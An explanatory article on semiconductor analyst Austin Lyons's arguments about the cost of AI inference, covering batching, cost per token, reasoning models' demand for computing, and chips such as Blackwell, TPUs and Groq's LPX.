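# Austin Lyons on the economics of AI inference and the computing demand of reasoning models

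## Who is Austin Lyons, and what does it cost to produce a token?

Austin Lyons is a semiconductor analyst who writes Chipstrat, a newsletter about chips, AI and business strategy. He holds a master's degree in electrical engineering from the University of Illinois and an MBA from the University of Iowa. Before becoming an analyst, he designed hardware at Intel, wrote software at startups and spent two years at John Deere as a product manager for autonomous tractors. In February 2025 he joined Creative Strategies, a research firm that advises technology companies, as Bajarin (2025) announced in *Creative Strategies Welcomes Austin Lyons to the Team*. Chipstrat continued as part of the firm's work. Lyons also hosts the podcast Semi Doped with Vikram Sekar, who writes his own chip newsletter.

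Since early 2025, Lyons has argued that running AI models, rather than training them, is becoming the main source of demand for AI chips, because newer models write far more text for each task. He therefore argues that companies should plan their chips and data centers around the cost, speed and energy of producing that text. In *Reasoning Models and DeepSeek, Semis Implications*, Lyons (2025) called letting a model think for longer "a new demand vector for AI compute".

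Much of Chipstrat is paywalled. A subscription costs $500 a year, and free readers get only the opening of each article, according to Sidestack's directory entry, *Chipstrat*. The newsletter directory Reletter lists a paid 2026 article on agent economics and who pays for inference. The account below therefore relies on the free parts of his reports and on podcast transcripts.

### From prompt to answer

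A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, mostly on GPUs, the parallel processors that Nvidia and AMD sell. A GPU's computing power and memory bandwidth both affect the cost. Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can do per second, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

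Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Lyons explained in *Enterprise AI*, a June 2025 report for Creative Strategies, that computing power limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode. During prefill, the GPU fetches a weight from memory and uses it on thousands of prompt tokens together, so it spends its time calculating. During decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to read the weights again for every token. It does little arithmetic with each weight and then waits for the next.

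Meta's model Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can read about 20 terabytes per second from memory, so one pass through those weights takes 7 milliseconds. At one token per pass, a lone user could get about 140 tokens per second from one such chip. Faster arithmetic would not raise that rate, because memory speed sets the limit.

The 20-terabyte figure comes from Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* (2026), a filmed blackboard lecture that works through this arithmetic in more detail than Lyons does. Pope runs the chip startup MatX, in which Patel has invested. Pope also says the two stages show up in public price lists, where AI companies have typically charged three to five times as much for an output token as for an input token. If prices follow costs, a fivefold gap means that a GPU in decode needs about five times as long to read memory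 as to do its arithmetic. That assumption is very uncertain, though Pope thinks competition keeps prices fairly close to costs.

Besides the weights, the GPU has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the conversation. The model refers back to all of those tokens to produce each new one, and the cache saves it from recalculating the results every time. Prefill fills the cache, and decode rereads it and adds to it at each step. The cache therefore grows with the conversation and takes longer to read.

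Companies don't publish how large these caches are, but Pope estimated their size from Google's prices. Google charged 50% more for its Gemini 3.1 model once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. Pope assumed that at about this length, reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. He guessed that the model uses 100 billion weights per token and arrived at roughly 1,700 bytes of cache per token, which he considered plausible if a little small. At that rate, one user's 200,000-token conversation takes up about a third of a gigabyte.

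Which stage takes longer depends on the task. Lyons wrote in the same report that prefill is often the bottleneck when a model condenses a stack of documents into a short answer. Decode takes most of the time when the model works through a problem step by step and writes at length. Reasoning models spend most of their time on decode because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each request also takes up more cache, as SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Reasoning model* notes.

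### Many users, one reading of the weights

Reading 140 gigabytes to produce one token for one person wastes an expensive machine, so the server batches requests. It collects them from many users and produces the next token for each in the same step, reading the weights only once. Pope says a token can cost a thousand times more without batching. He compares the process to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, carrying whichever requests are ready. A request that just misses one train waits at most about 20 milliseconds for the next, a delay no reader would notice.

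How far can an operator push this? Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one GPU with short conversations. The time for one step is the larger of two quantities:

- reading time = size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × number of users ÷ operations per second

The 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The number of users appears only in the second line. As long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, another user does not lengthen the step, and the cost per token falls in proportion to batch size. Once the two times are equal, more users lengthen the step for everyone, and the cost per token stops falling.

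Pope estimates that the two times are equal at about 300 users on most GPUs, for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights per token. A large batch still needs nearly all the weights across its users, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic time shrinks, and the best batch size grows. For the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, Pope multiplies the 300 by eight and gets 2,000 to 3,000 users. His weight counts for DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion used per token out of about 700 billion, would give about 5,700, so his estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three.

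The KV cache limits how much batching can save. All users share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, so a larger batch means more caches to read. Batching can make the cost of reading weights almost vanish for each token, but not the cost of reading caches or doing the arithmetic, so a token always has some minimum cost. Pope and Patel therefore expect little from a hypothetical "slow mode" for patient customers, because waiting longer saves hardly anything once the batch is large.

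Large AI companies can easily fill a batch. Pope estimates that one well-filled system produces about 128,000 tokens per second, perhaps a thousandth of what Google's Gemini was producing worldwide in 2025. A hospital or a bank that runs a model for its own staff may have too few requests to fill a batch, so it can pay much more per token for the same model on the same rented machine. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), which measures costs on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, finds that adding requests lowers the cost per token most steeply at the lightest loads. It also cites an earlier test by the developers of the medical model WiNGPT, in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

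### The price of speed

The cost per token is a system's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The hourly cost can be a rental price (Erdil uses $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 GPU) or an owner's total cost for hardware, electricity and upkeep, spread over the equipment's life.

Suppose a machine costs $36 an hour to run and serves 200 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens per second. It produces 10,000 tokens per second, or 36 million an hour, at a cost of $1 per million. If the operator limits the machine to 20 users, each gets 150 tokens per second, but total output drops to 3,000 tokens per second, or 10.8 million an hour. The machine still costs $36 an hour, so the cost per million tokens rises to $3.33.

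The 20 users get faster answers because each step involves fewer caches and less arithmetic. But the machine still has to read the weights, however few people it serves. Suppose that each step takes a fixed time for the weights plus an equal amount for each user. The two settings above then imply about 5.2 milliseconds for the weights and 0.07 for each user, and from these one can fill in other settings for the same invented machine:

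| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per hour, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 36 million | $1.00 |
| 60 | 104 | 22.4 million | $1.60 |
| 20 | 150 | 10.8 million | $3.33 |
| 1 | 190 | 0.7 million | about $53 |

The first doubling of speed is fairly cheap. The last step, from 150 to 190 tokens per second, multiplies the cost by sixteen.

Some AI coding tools already sell this tradeoff. Patel opens the lecture with their "fast mode", which costs six times the usual price for 2.5 times the speed. That is a worse deal than the first and third rows of the table show, where three times the speed costs 3.3 times as much, but a price also reflects what customers in a hurry are willing to pay.

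An operator can also gain speed by spreading the model over more GPUs, so that each has a smaller share of the weights to read. But the GPUs then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model. This takes longer as GPUs are added, and past a certain number it makes the answers slower. Erdil works out where this happens in a simplified model that assumes plenty of requests, short conversations and unlimited network capacity. A token costs about three times as much at the fastest setting as at the cheapest. Erdil's estimates were reasonably close to the market of 2024, when the fastest provider of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens per second at 90 cents per million, within a factor of two of the top speed Erdil calculated.

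Some settings are inefficient. If the invented machine served 100 users at 50 tokens per second each, a million tokens would cost $2, but the same machine could serve 200 users at that speed for half the cost per token. The Pareto frontier excludes such settings. It consists of the best available combinations of throughput (tokens per second for all users together) and token speed (tokens per second for each user), where increasing one always reduces the other.

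Lyons uses this curve often. In *Quick Takes* (2026), a podcast episode on Nvidia's annual conference, Sekar and Lyons describe Nvidia's version, which plots throughput against token speed, which Nvidia calls interactivity. Nvidia now divides the curve into price tiers. It also compares systems that draw the same amount of power, which is useful to a data center short of electricity but leaves out the price of the hardware. A system could lead on Nvidia's chart and still produce more expensive tokens if it cost enough to buy. Erdil plots token speed against dollars per million tokens, which is more directly useful to buyers.

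Each frontier belongs to one combination of model, hardware and software, and a better system can be ahead on both axes at once. Pope made this point to Lyons in Sekar and Lyons's interview *Reiner Pope (MatX)* (2026). His argument uses Little's law, a result from queueing theory: the number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes 20 seconds, 200 are in progress. Hardware that finishes each in 10 seconds has only 100 in progress and needs to hold only 100 caches. The operator can use the freed memory for longer conversations or more users, so Pope argues that low latency (a short wait for the answer) also improves throughput. He is selling chips on this promise, but the arithmetic is sound and applies to any system whose memory is full of KV caches.

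## Why does Lyons expect reasoning models to drive the demand for computing?

Lyons's argument starts with a graph that OpenAI published with o1, its September 2024 reasoning model. The longer o1 thought about a problem, the more often it got the answer right. In his February 2025 report on the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Lyons pointed out that the graph has a logarithmic scale, so each step up in accuracy takes ten times as much thinking time. The same weights give better answers when they run for longer, without any retraining, and OpenAI can adjust the amount of thinking for each request or customer.

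This is test-time scaling, and a simple formula describes it:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(computing spent on the answer)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive the same straight line from a mathematical model in which a language model searches step by step through a network of skills. A system can also multiply the tokens by writing many answers in parallel, rather than thinking in one long chain, and picking the most common answer.

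Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems after one second of thinking and 60% after ten seconds. If the pattern continues, it needs 100 seconds to reach 70% and almost 17 minutes to reach 80%. Reasoning models will therefore need an enormous amount of computing if customers want 80%, but very little if 60% is enough. Lyons mostly emphasizes the first possibility, though he grants that simple questions, such as what the capital of Spain is, don't require a reasoning model, and that extra thinking sometimes leads these models to a wrong answer.

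Lyons argued that before o1, a company needed thousands of GPUs to train a large model but could run the finished model on a server with eight, adding servers as it gained users. A reasoning model fits on the same server but may keep it busy for 20 seconds per request. This leaves out batching, but a request that stays in the batch for 20 seconds still takes up room that several short ones could have used.

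### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek published its method for building a reasoning model, while OpenAI had said little about how it built o1. DeepSeek started with an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learned to reason without any worked examples, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix that, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples, and later added about 800,000 samples generated by its own models. Lyons concluded that other laboratories could now build reasoning models without large budgets, and that each new model would need chips to run on.

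Lyons described three kinds of scaling, each of which improves a model by using more computing. In pretraining, a larger model learns from more text. In reinforcement learning, the model gets more practice at solving problems. In test-time scaling, which comes after both, the model thinks for longer about a user's request. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pretraining was running out of data because "there's only one internet". Lyons accepted that data was the main bottleneck in pretraining but saw room to grow in the other two.

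On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about half a trillion dollars in market value, partly because investors were worried by a table in DeepSeek's paper on V3 that put the cost of training at $5.6 million. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, published that March, Lyons (2025) called comparing the two figures apples-to-oranges. DeepSeek's figure covers only the computing for the final training run. Altman never explained what his included, and it may have covered salaries, data and failed experiments. It may also have covered computing alone, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days would cost $108 million.

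Lyons also noticed that an American laboratory raising money benefits from reporting a high training cost, while a Chinese one with restricted access to chips benefits from reporting a low one. Anthropic later said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had cost "tens of millions" to train, still several times DeepSeek's figure. Lyons attributed DeepSeek's low cost to engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process and move, and scheduled the work so that its 2,048 GPUs spent less time waiting for data.

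This is a good reply to the panic over training budgets, but it doesn't address the investors' underlying worry that a laboratory able to train a model for less might buy fewer chips. Lyons had answered that worry in February, arguing that laboratories want better models and so will spend the savings on more intelligence from the same data center. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century observation that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. It holds only when use grows faster than efficiency. Four days after the crash, Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Debates* that prices for Nvidia's H100 GPUs were soaring, an early sign in Lyons's favor.

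### Four numbers to multiply

Lyons does not write his argument as an equation, but it fits one:

demand for computing = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computing per token

A more efficient model needs less computing per token. Total demand for computing still rises if the number of users, tasks per user and tokens per task together grow by a larger factor than computing per token falls. For example, if each task uses ten times as many tokens but each token needs a tenth of the computing, the two changes cancel, and demand grows only if there are more users or more tasks per user.

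By March 2026 Lyons had a longer account, taken from Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's keynote at the company's annual conference. On the podcast, Sekar and Lyons went through Huang's three eras. In the first, companies bought GPUs to train chatbots, which were impressive but unreliable. The second began with o1 in late 2024. Models that thought for longer needed "maybe 10x the tokens", and people had more reason to use them because they could trust the answers more. The third began around the end of 2025 with agents, programs such as Claude Code in which a model works through a job in many steps and calls other software. Lyons put that at another tenfold increase.

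Together the two steps make a hundredfold increase. Lyons offered them as orders of magnitude, without measurements, and the second is easy to count twice. If a programmer gives one instruction and the agent then calls the model 200 times, one can count the calls as 200 tasks or as one task with a great many tokens, but counting them both ways would inflate the product.

Nvidia's own figures allow a rough calculation of what happens to the cost of a task. Lyons (2025), in *Nvidia 4Q25 Earnings*, quoted the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, who said that a reasoning model can need 100 times more computing per task than a model that answers at once. She also said that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs cut the cost of inference to as little as a twentieth of what it was on the older Hopper generation. So:

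100 times the computing ÷ 20 times lower cost = 5 times the cost per task

A task can therefore cost five times as much even after a very large improvement in the chips. Kress also claimed that Blackwell has up to 25 times the throughput. If that holds for each GPU, the reasoning task uses four times as many GPUs as the simple one did before Blackwell.

Both inputs are a seller's best-case figures, and the answer is very sensitive to the first one. In his June 2025 report for Creative Strategies, Lyons wrote that reasoning models often generate ten times as many tokens. If we use 10 instead of 100 and keep the computing per token the same, the task costs half as much as before. Spending on inference would then grow only if people gave the models more than twice as many tasks. That may well have happened, but growth in the number of tasks is a different argument from the one about longer thinking.

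### Two weak points in the 2025 report

Lyons wrote in February 2025 that "all GPU demand before September 2024" came from pretraining. This is wrong. Nvidia had said in February 2024 that about 40% of its data center revenue was already for inference, a figure Lyons himself cited in June 2025. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite older figures as well. Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and the share was 65% for a language model at Meta in 2022. The Google figure is weak evidence about GPU sales because it reflects products such as search, which run largely on Google's own chips. It is still true that only the few companies that trained large models needed to buy 10,000 GPUs at once.

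His other slip concerns prices. OpenAI charged 7.3 times as much for its small reasoning model o3-mini as for GPT-4o mini, which answers at once, and Lyons attributed the difference to heavy GPU use during reasoning. But OpenAI charges by the token, so a model that generates ten times as many tokens already costs ten times as much to use at the same price per token. With the 7.3-fold price gap as well, the same task would cost 73 times as much. Longer reasoning explains some of the gap in price per token, since it also enlarges the KV cache. The rest must have another cause, perhaps a bigger model or a wider profit margin on a product with few rivals.

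### How many tokens?

The token counts support Lyons's view better than either of those. He quoted a statement by Nvidia that Microsoft processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. That is about 13 million per second.

A year later, the token counts were far larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collects several from that spring in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, over 90 times Microsoft's earlier rate. The newsletter Exponential View put the worldwide total at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both counts had been growing roughly tenfold a year. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, more than half of what Microsoft had processed in that whole quarter of 2025.

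New users alone cannot account for that growth. ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in early 2025 to just over a billion in August 2026, an increase of about 2.5 times, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that also covers Anthropic's rivals. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different companies, but most of the tenfold growth must come from more tasks per user and more tokens per task.

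The models are not necessarily thinking ten times as long, because Google's count very likely includes the tokens they read as well as those they write. Epoch AI assumes that models read eight tokens for each one they write, which would mean Google's models write about 130 million per second. For coding agents it assumes a ratio of at least 25 to one, because an agent rereads files and earlier steps. The growth therefore fits Lyons's third era, agents, better than his second. The counts also mix small models with large ones, so computing per token may have fallen while the totals rose.

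Long prompts have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated how much output Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. Those GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch modeled prefill and decode separately and adjusted the result to match 111 test runs on real hardware.

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Tokens written per second, all Blackwell GPUs |
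|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, mostly because the GPUs have more tokens to read. But the total number of tokens they read and write per second also falls, to about a third with the longest prompts. Agents therefore raise the last number in the formula as well as the middle two.

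Epoch AI puts demand at somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens per second, a range so wide that the chips of late 2025 might have been ample or far too few. The growth rates are more useful to compare, at about tenfold a year for demand and 3.4-fold for supply. If both continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year. They can't both continue for long, since higher prices would push some users to smaller models and lead others to stop using AI. There are already signs of strain. Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra says the company blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

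### Training or inference?

Lyons's strongest claim is that inference is overtaking training as the main source of demand. AI labs rarely publish how much they spend on each, and the best estimates are for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, or 26% of the total. These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. They also probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

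In 2025 the split between inference and research and training was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing bill that year at $16.3 billion, so inference cost about $8 billion, more than four times as much as the year before. Research and training rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion, so about two thirds of the total increase went to inference. Epoch AI has elsewhere assumed an inference share of 40%, which would mean about half of the increase went to inference. Under either estimate, Lyons was right that spending would shift toward inference, but he was early about how far, because training and research still took at least as much computing as inference did.

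Inference took less than half of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025, and the company's 2026 accounts give only limited evidence of what has changed. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion, with no breakdown between training and inference. According to Sacra, computing and infrastructure cost 4.3 times as much over the first nine months as a year earlier, while revenue was 13 times as high. Since Anthropic earns its revenue by running models for customers, inference has probably taken a growing share of the spending, though a wider profit margin on each token would produce the same pattern.

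There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that inference will use far more computing than training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Companies trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much computing to process as a token at inference, so training and inference used about the same amount. Epoch AI argues that this balance is to be expected, because a laboratory can train a model for longer so that it needs less computing to answer well, or let a weaker model think for longer. If inference came to use far more computing than training, extra training would save more computing than it used. On this view, computing for training and inference grows together, and reasoning models increase both.

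None of these splits covers the whole market. The five laboratories that Epoch AI tracks had the equivalent of about 6 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, while it estimates the world total at around 20 million. Much of the rest belongs to companies that use it for other things, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. To practice on a problem, a reasoning model generates many attempts, which for the GPU is ordinary decode. Only the later step that adjusts the weights is training in the conventional sense. Accountants book the whole process as research and training, so the OpenAI figures understate how much of the computing goes into producing tokens. Nobody has published a figure for that share. The share matters a good deal for Lyons, because a chip that is good at generating tokens for customers is also good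 at generating them for reinforcement learning.

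## What does Lyons think this demand means for chip design?

Colette Kress said on Nvidia's earnings call that customers had earmarked many of the early GB200s, systems built from Nvidia's new Blackwell GPUs, for inference. That was a first for a new Nvidia design. In early 2025 many people had expected companies to buy Blackwell GPUs for training and move their older Hopper GPUs to inference. Lyons concluded in March 2025 that companies now choose which chip to buy for inference by its cost per token. An old chip costs nothing extra to keep using, but a company that sells tokens in large numbers can save money by buying a new one that makes them far more cheaply.

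Kress's figures give Blackwell up to 25 times Hopper's throughput at a twentieth of the cost per token. If both describe the same setup, the newer GPU costs only 1.25 times as much to own and run, which is a generous assumption. Later tests by SemiAnalysis still support Lyons's conclusion. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras* that a rack of GB300s, a later version of Blackwell, had 20 times the throughput of Hopper H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. Even if the newer GPU cost three times as much per hour, its tokens would cost about a seventh as much as Hopper's at the lower speed and a thirty-third as much at the higher one.

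Better transistors account for little of this. Jensen Huang said in his March 2026 keynote that they alone would have made the new generation perhaps one and a half times as fast (Nvidia, 2026). Much of the rest comes from connecting more GPUs. Nvidia's fastest links joined eight GPUs in a Hopper server but join 72 in a Blackwell rack, so each GPU has a smaller share of the weights to read. Blackwell can also store weights as 4-bit numbers, which halves the amount of data to read compared with 8-bit numbers. A buyer who cares about cost per token therefore has to compare whole systems, including their software.

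### GPUs against chips built only for AI

An AI ASIC, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is a chip designed specifically for AI work. It can leave out circuits that other software needs, so it should be cheaper than a GPU for the same work.

Lyons mostly accepted Huang's answer, which starts with flexibility. The same Blackwell machines can do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, so a company that owns them does not have to guess how much of each it will need. Lyons noticed that some ASICs are flexible too, because Google trains and runs its models on TPUs. Other ASICs can't train models or have too little memory for large ones.

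Lyons's favorite argument from the call was that a company with limited space and electricity has to give up Nvidia racks to make room for a rival's, and its engineers have to adapt their software. Plenty of chips look better than Nvidia's on paper but are never deployed. Lyons asked where Microsoft's own chip, Maia, was, and concluded that GPUs remain the default "until widely proven otherwise".

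As a counterexample, Lyons noted that Anthropic was already using Amazon's Trainium2 for fast inference and planned a huge training cluster of the same chips. Anthropic said Trainium2 offered good performance per dollar, particularly when memory bandwidth is the limit, as it is in decode. Lyons discounted this example because Amazon's funding gave Anthropic an unusual reason to put up with the work of switching, and he doubted that an independent developer would do the same. But he took seriously a demonstration in which Claude read about 100,000 tokens of Trainium documentation and then wrote code for the chip. If AI models can adapt the software, much of the work of switching disappears.

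The counterexample has since become the normal case among the largest buyers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 used TPUs and Trainium for most of their training and inference infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. The glossary also gives the measured cost of a million tokens when all the chips use 8-bit numbers: $0.181 on Google's Ironwood TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. The Nvidia chips also have a 4-bit mode, which Ironwood lacks, so Nvidia is somewhat more competitive than these prices suggest.

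Google has also invested in Anthropic, so Lyons could discount the TPU deal for the same reason. Reiner Pope of MatX gave Lyons a more general explanation in Sekar and Lyons's *Reiner Pope (MatX)*. An AI lab needs 50 to 100 very good engineers to support another kind of chip. At a million dollars each, 100 engineers cost $100 million a year. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing recovers that if the new chip saves 1%. The TPU's advantage over the B200 in that test was 18%. A company that spends $5 million a year on computing could never justify the team. Lyons's argument about switching costs is therefore sound for most companies but weak for the few that buy most of the chips.

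Huang argues more boldly that a badly designed chip would be too expensive even if it were free. He put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center without any computers at $40 billion over 15 years, or $2.7 billion a year. Pope says Nvidia's chips sell for $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which is about $3.5 billion a year over five years. On those figures, a free chip would cut the total by more than half. It would cost more per token than Nvidia's only if it produced less than about half as many tokens from the same electricity, so Huang's argument applies to poor chips but not to the TPU.

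### Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs

Lyons's June 2025 report for Creative Strategies covered the software that assigns work to the chips. Prefill needs computing power and decode needs memory bandwidth, so a GPU that does both always leaves one of the two partly idle. Buying more of the same GPUs doesn't help, because each has the same problem.

Nvidia's Dynamo software, announced in March 2025, splits the stages between two groups of GPUs. A GPU in the first group processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. Dynamo then passes the cache to a GPU in the second group, which writes the answer. Pope estimates that the cache for a 200,000-token conversation is about a third of a gigabyte, which Nvidia's newest network cards could in principle transfer in about two milliseconds. Dynamo also monitors both groups and moves GPUs to whichever has fallen behind.

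Lyons thinks reasoning models make this necessary because they change how many GPUs each stage needs, so no fixed split between prefill and decode keeps working. A company might need most of its GPUs for prefill in the morning, when employees are summarizing long documents, and most of them for decode in the afternoon, when an agent is working through a hard problem. Without software to move GPUs between the stages, the company has to buy enough for the busiest hour of each. Lyons wrote that Dynamo makes reasoning affordable for ordinary companies, but he gave no measurements to support this. He also acknowledged that good engineers can build such a system themselves, though with difficulty.

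### From one best chip to several

On a March 2026 podcast about Huang's keynote, Lyons and his co-host Sekar discussed the split between prefill and decode. Lyons concluded that once separate machines handle the two stages, those machines can be of different kinds. Nvidia had previously presented its GPUs as the best choice everywhere on the Pareto frontier of throughput and token speed. Lyons now saw an "implicit acknowledgement" that one kind of chip could not serve every customer equally well.

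Huang divided the curve into price tiers, and Nvidia lists the model and the amount of stored context behind each:

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Weights in the model | Tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 235 billion | 32,000 |
| Medium | $3 | 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | 2 trillion | 128,000 |
| Premium | $45 | 2 trillion | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | 2 trillion | 400,000 |

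The last two rows have the same model and context, so the extra $105 pays only for speed. These prices are illustrative, not real. Huang remarked that a researcher using 50 million tokens a day at the top price would be no great expense, but that usage would cost $7,500 a day.

Nvidia projects revenue by multiplying the electricity assigned to each tier by the tokens produced per unit of electricity and by the token price, then adding up the results. With a quarter of the power in each of the first four tiers, the projected revenue of its new Vera Rubin system is five times that of Blackwell. The calculation keeps prices fixed while the supply of expensive tokens grows enormously, and competition would very likely push those prices down. Lyons objected instead that the chart suits Anthropic, which sells tokens, but that most companies sell things like tractors, groceries or hotel rooms, and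 for them tokens are a cost.

Other chip designers are also specializing. Google plans separate TPUs for training and inference in late 2027, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Lyons pointed out that an open system might let a customer run prefill on Nvidia's chips and decode on a startup's, or prefill on Intel's and decode on Nvidia's. That would make it easier for a rival to enter the market, since its chip would only have to be good at one stage. But specializing conflicts with the argument from flexibility that he had accepted a year earlier, because a chip that only does decode is useless if its owner needs to do more training. Nvidia's plans show the risk of specializing. It announced a prefill chip, Rubin CPX, in 2025, but Lyons noticed that Huang did not mention it in the 2026 keynote.

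Agents also create demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), because the programs an agent calls mostly run on them. Nvidia now sells whole racks of its Vera CPU. Lyons explained that a CPU with more cores can run more agents at the same time, and Sekar thinks some systems may end up with more CPUs than GPUs. Sekar was not convinced that Vera is the best choice, because it runs 176 threads at once while AMD's forthcoming Venice runs 512.

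### The Groq 3 LPX

The most specialized of Nvidia's new products came from Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025 while hiring its team. GPUs keep a model's weights in HBM, stacks of memory beside the processor. Groq's chips keep them in SRAM, which sits on the chip itself and is much faster but holds very little. Nvidia gives the Groq chip's specifications, and the GPU's bandwidth comes from More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*:

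| | One Groq 3 chip | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 0.5 gigabytes of SRAM | 288 gigabytes of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 terabytes per second | about 22 terabytes per second |
| Time to read all of it once | 3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |

Decode speed depends on how quickly the system can read the weights, which favors SRAM (last row), but SRAM holds far less data (first row). An LPX rack has 256 Groq chips and 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. At one byte per weight, the 2-trillion-weight model in Nvidia's top tiers would need about 4,000 chips, or 16 racks. Lyons recalled that a model with only 70 billion weights took 576 of Groq's earlier chips, a requirement that had kept the company small.

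Nvidia's solution, which it explains in a technical article, is to give the Groq chips only part of the work. The Rubin GPUs do all the prefill. In decode, every layer of the model has two steps. The attention step rereads the KV cache, which is large and keeps growing, so it stays on the GPUs. The feed-forward step uses most of the weights, which never change, so the Groq chips do that. Dynamo coordinates the exchange, and the intermediate results travel back and forth for every layer of every token. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token gets one millisecond. In a model with 60 layers, that is about 17 microseconds per layer, including the trip to the other rack and back. A smaller model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check would ease this time limit.

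Huang says GPUs alone run out of bandwidth before they reach 1,000 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia projects that adding LPX gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt and up to 10 times the revenue of the older GB200. The throughput figure applies at 400 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the GB200 does badly. Huang said Vera Rubin without Groq gives a tenfold gain in the most expensive tier. If he was also referring to 400 tokens per second per user, the Groq chips add a factor of about 3.5.

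By August 2026 LPX was in full production, and Nvidia reported a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, the system generated 3,400 tokens per second, four times as many as the nearest competitor. The test used Gemma 4 31B, whose 31 billion weights fit in a quarter of one rack at one byte each, so the result is weak evidence about the cost of a model 60 times larger. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* likewise names the economics of deployment, the range of models and utilization as the larger tests.

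Sekar estimated that 10 to 25% of inference needs such speed, and Lyons agreed. Sekar took the lower number from his recollection of what Meta had said about its own needs and the higher one from Huang. But Huang's 25% was the share of a data center he would give to Groq chips if much of its work were coding or similarly valuable, and he would install none for mostly high-throughput work. A quarter of a data center also produces much less than a quarter of its tokens when it runs at the expensive end of the curve. Sekar's range is therefore probably too high as a share of tokens, which strengthens his main point that most inference will stay on chips with HBM.

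### Does speed also save memory?

Pope argued from Little's law that a faster system has fewer KV caches to hold at once. At 10 requests per second, cutting the time for each request from 30 seconds to 15 reduces the number of caches from 300 to 150. If each cache takes a third of a gigabyte, the memory needed falls from about 100 gigabytes to 50.

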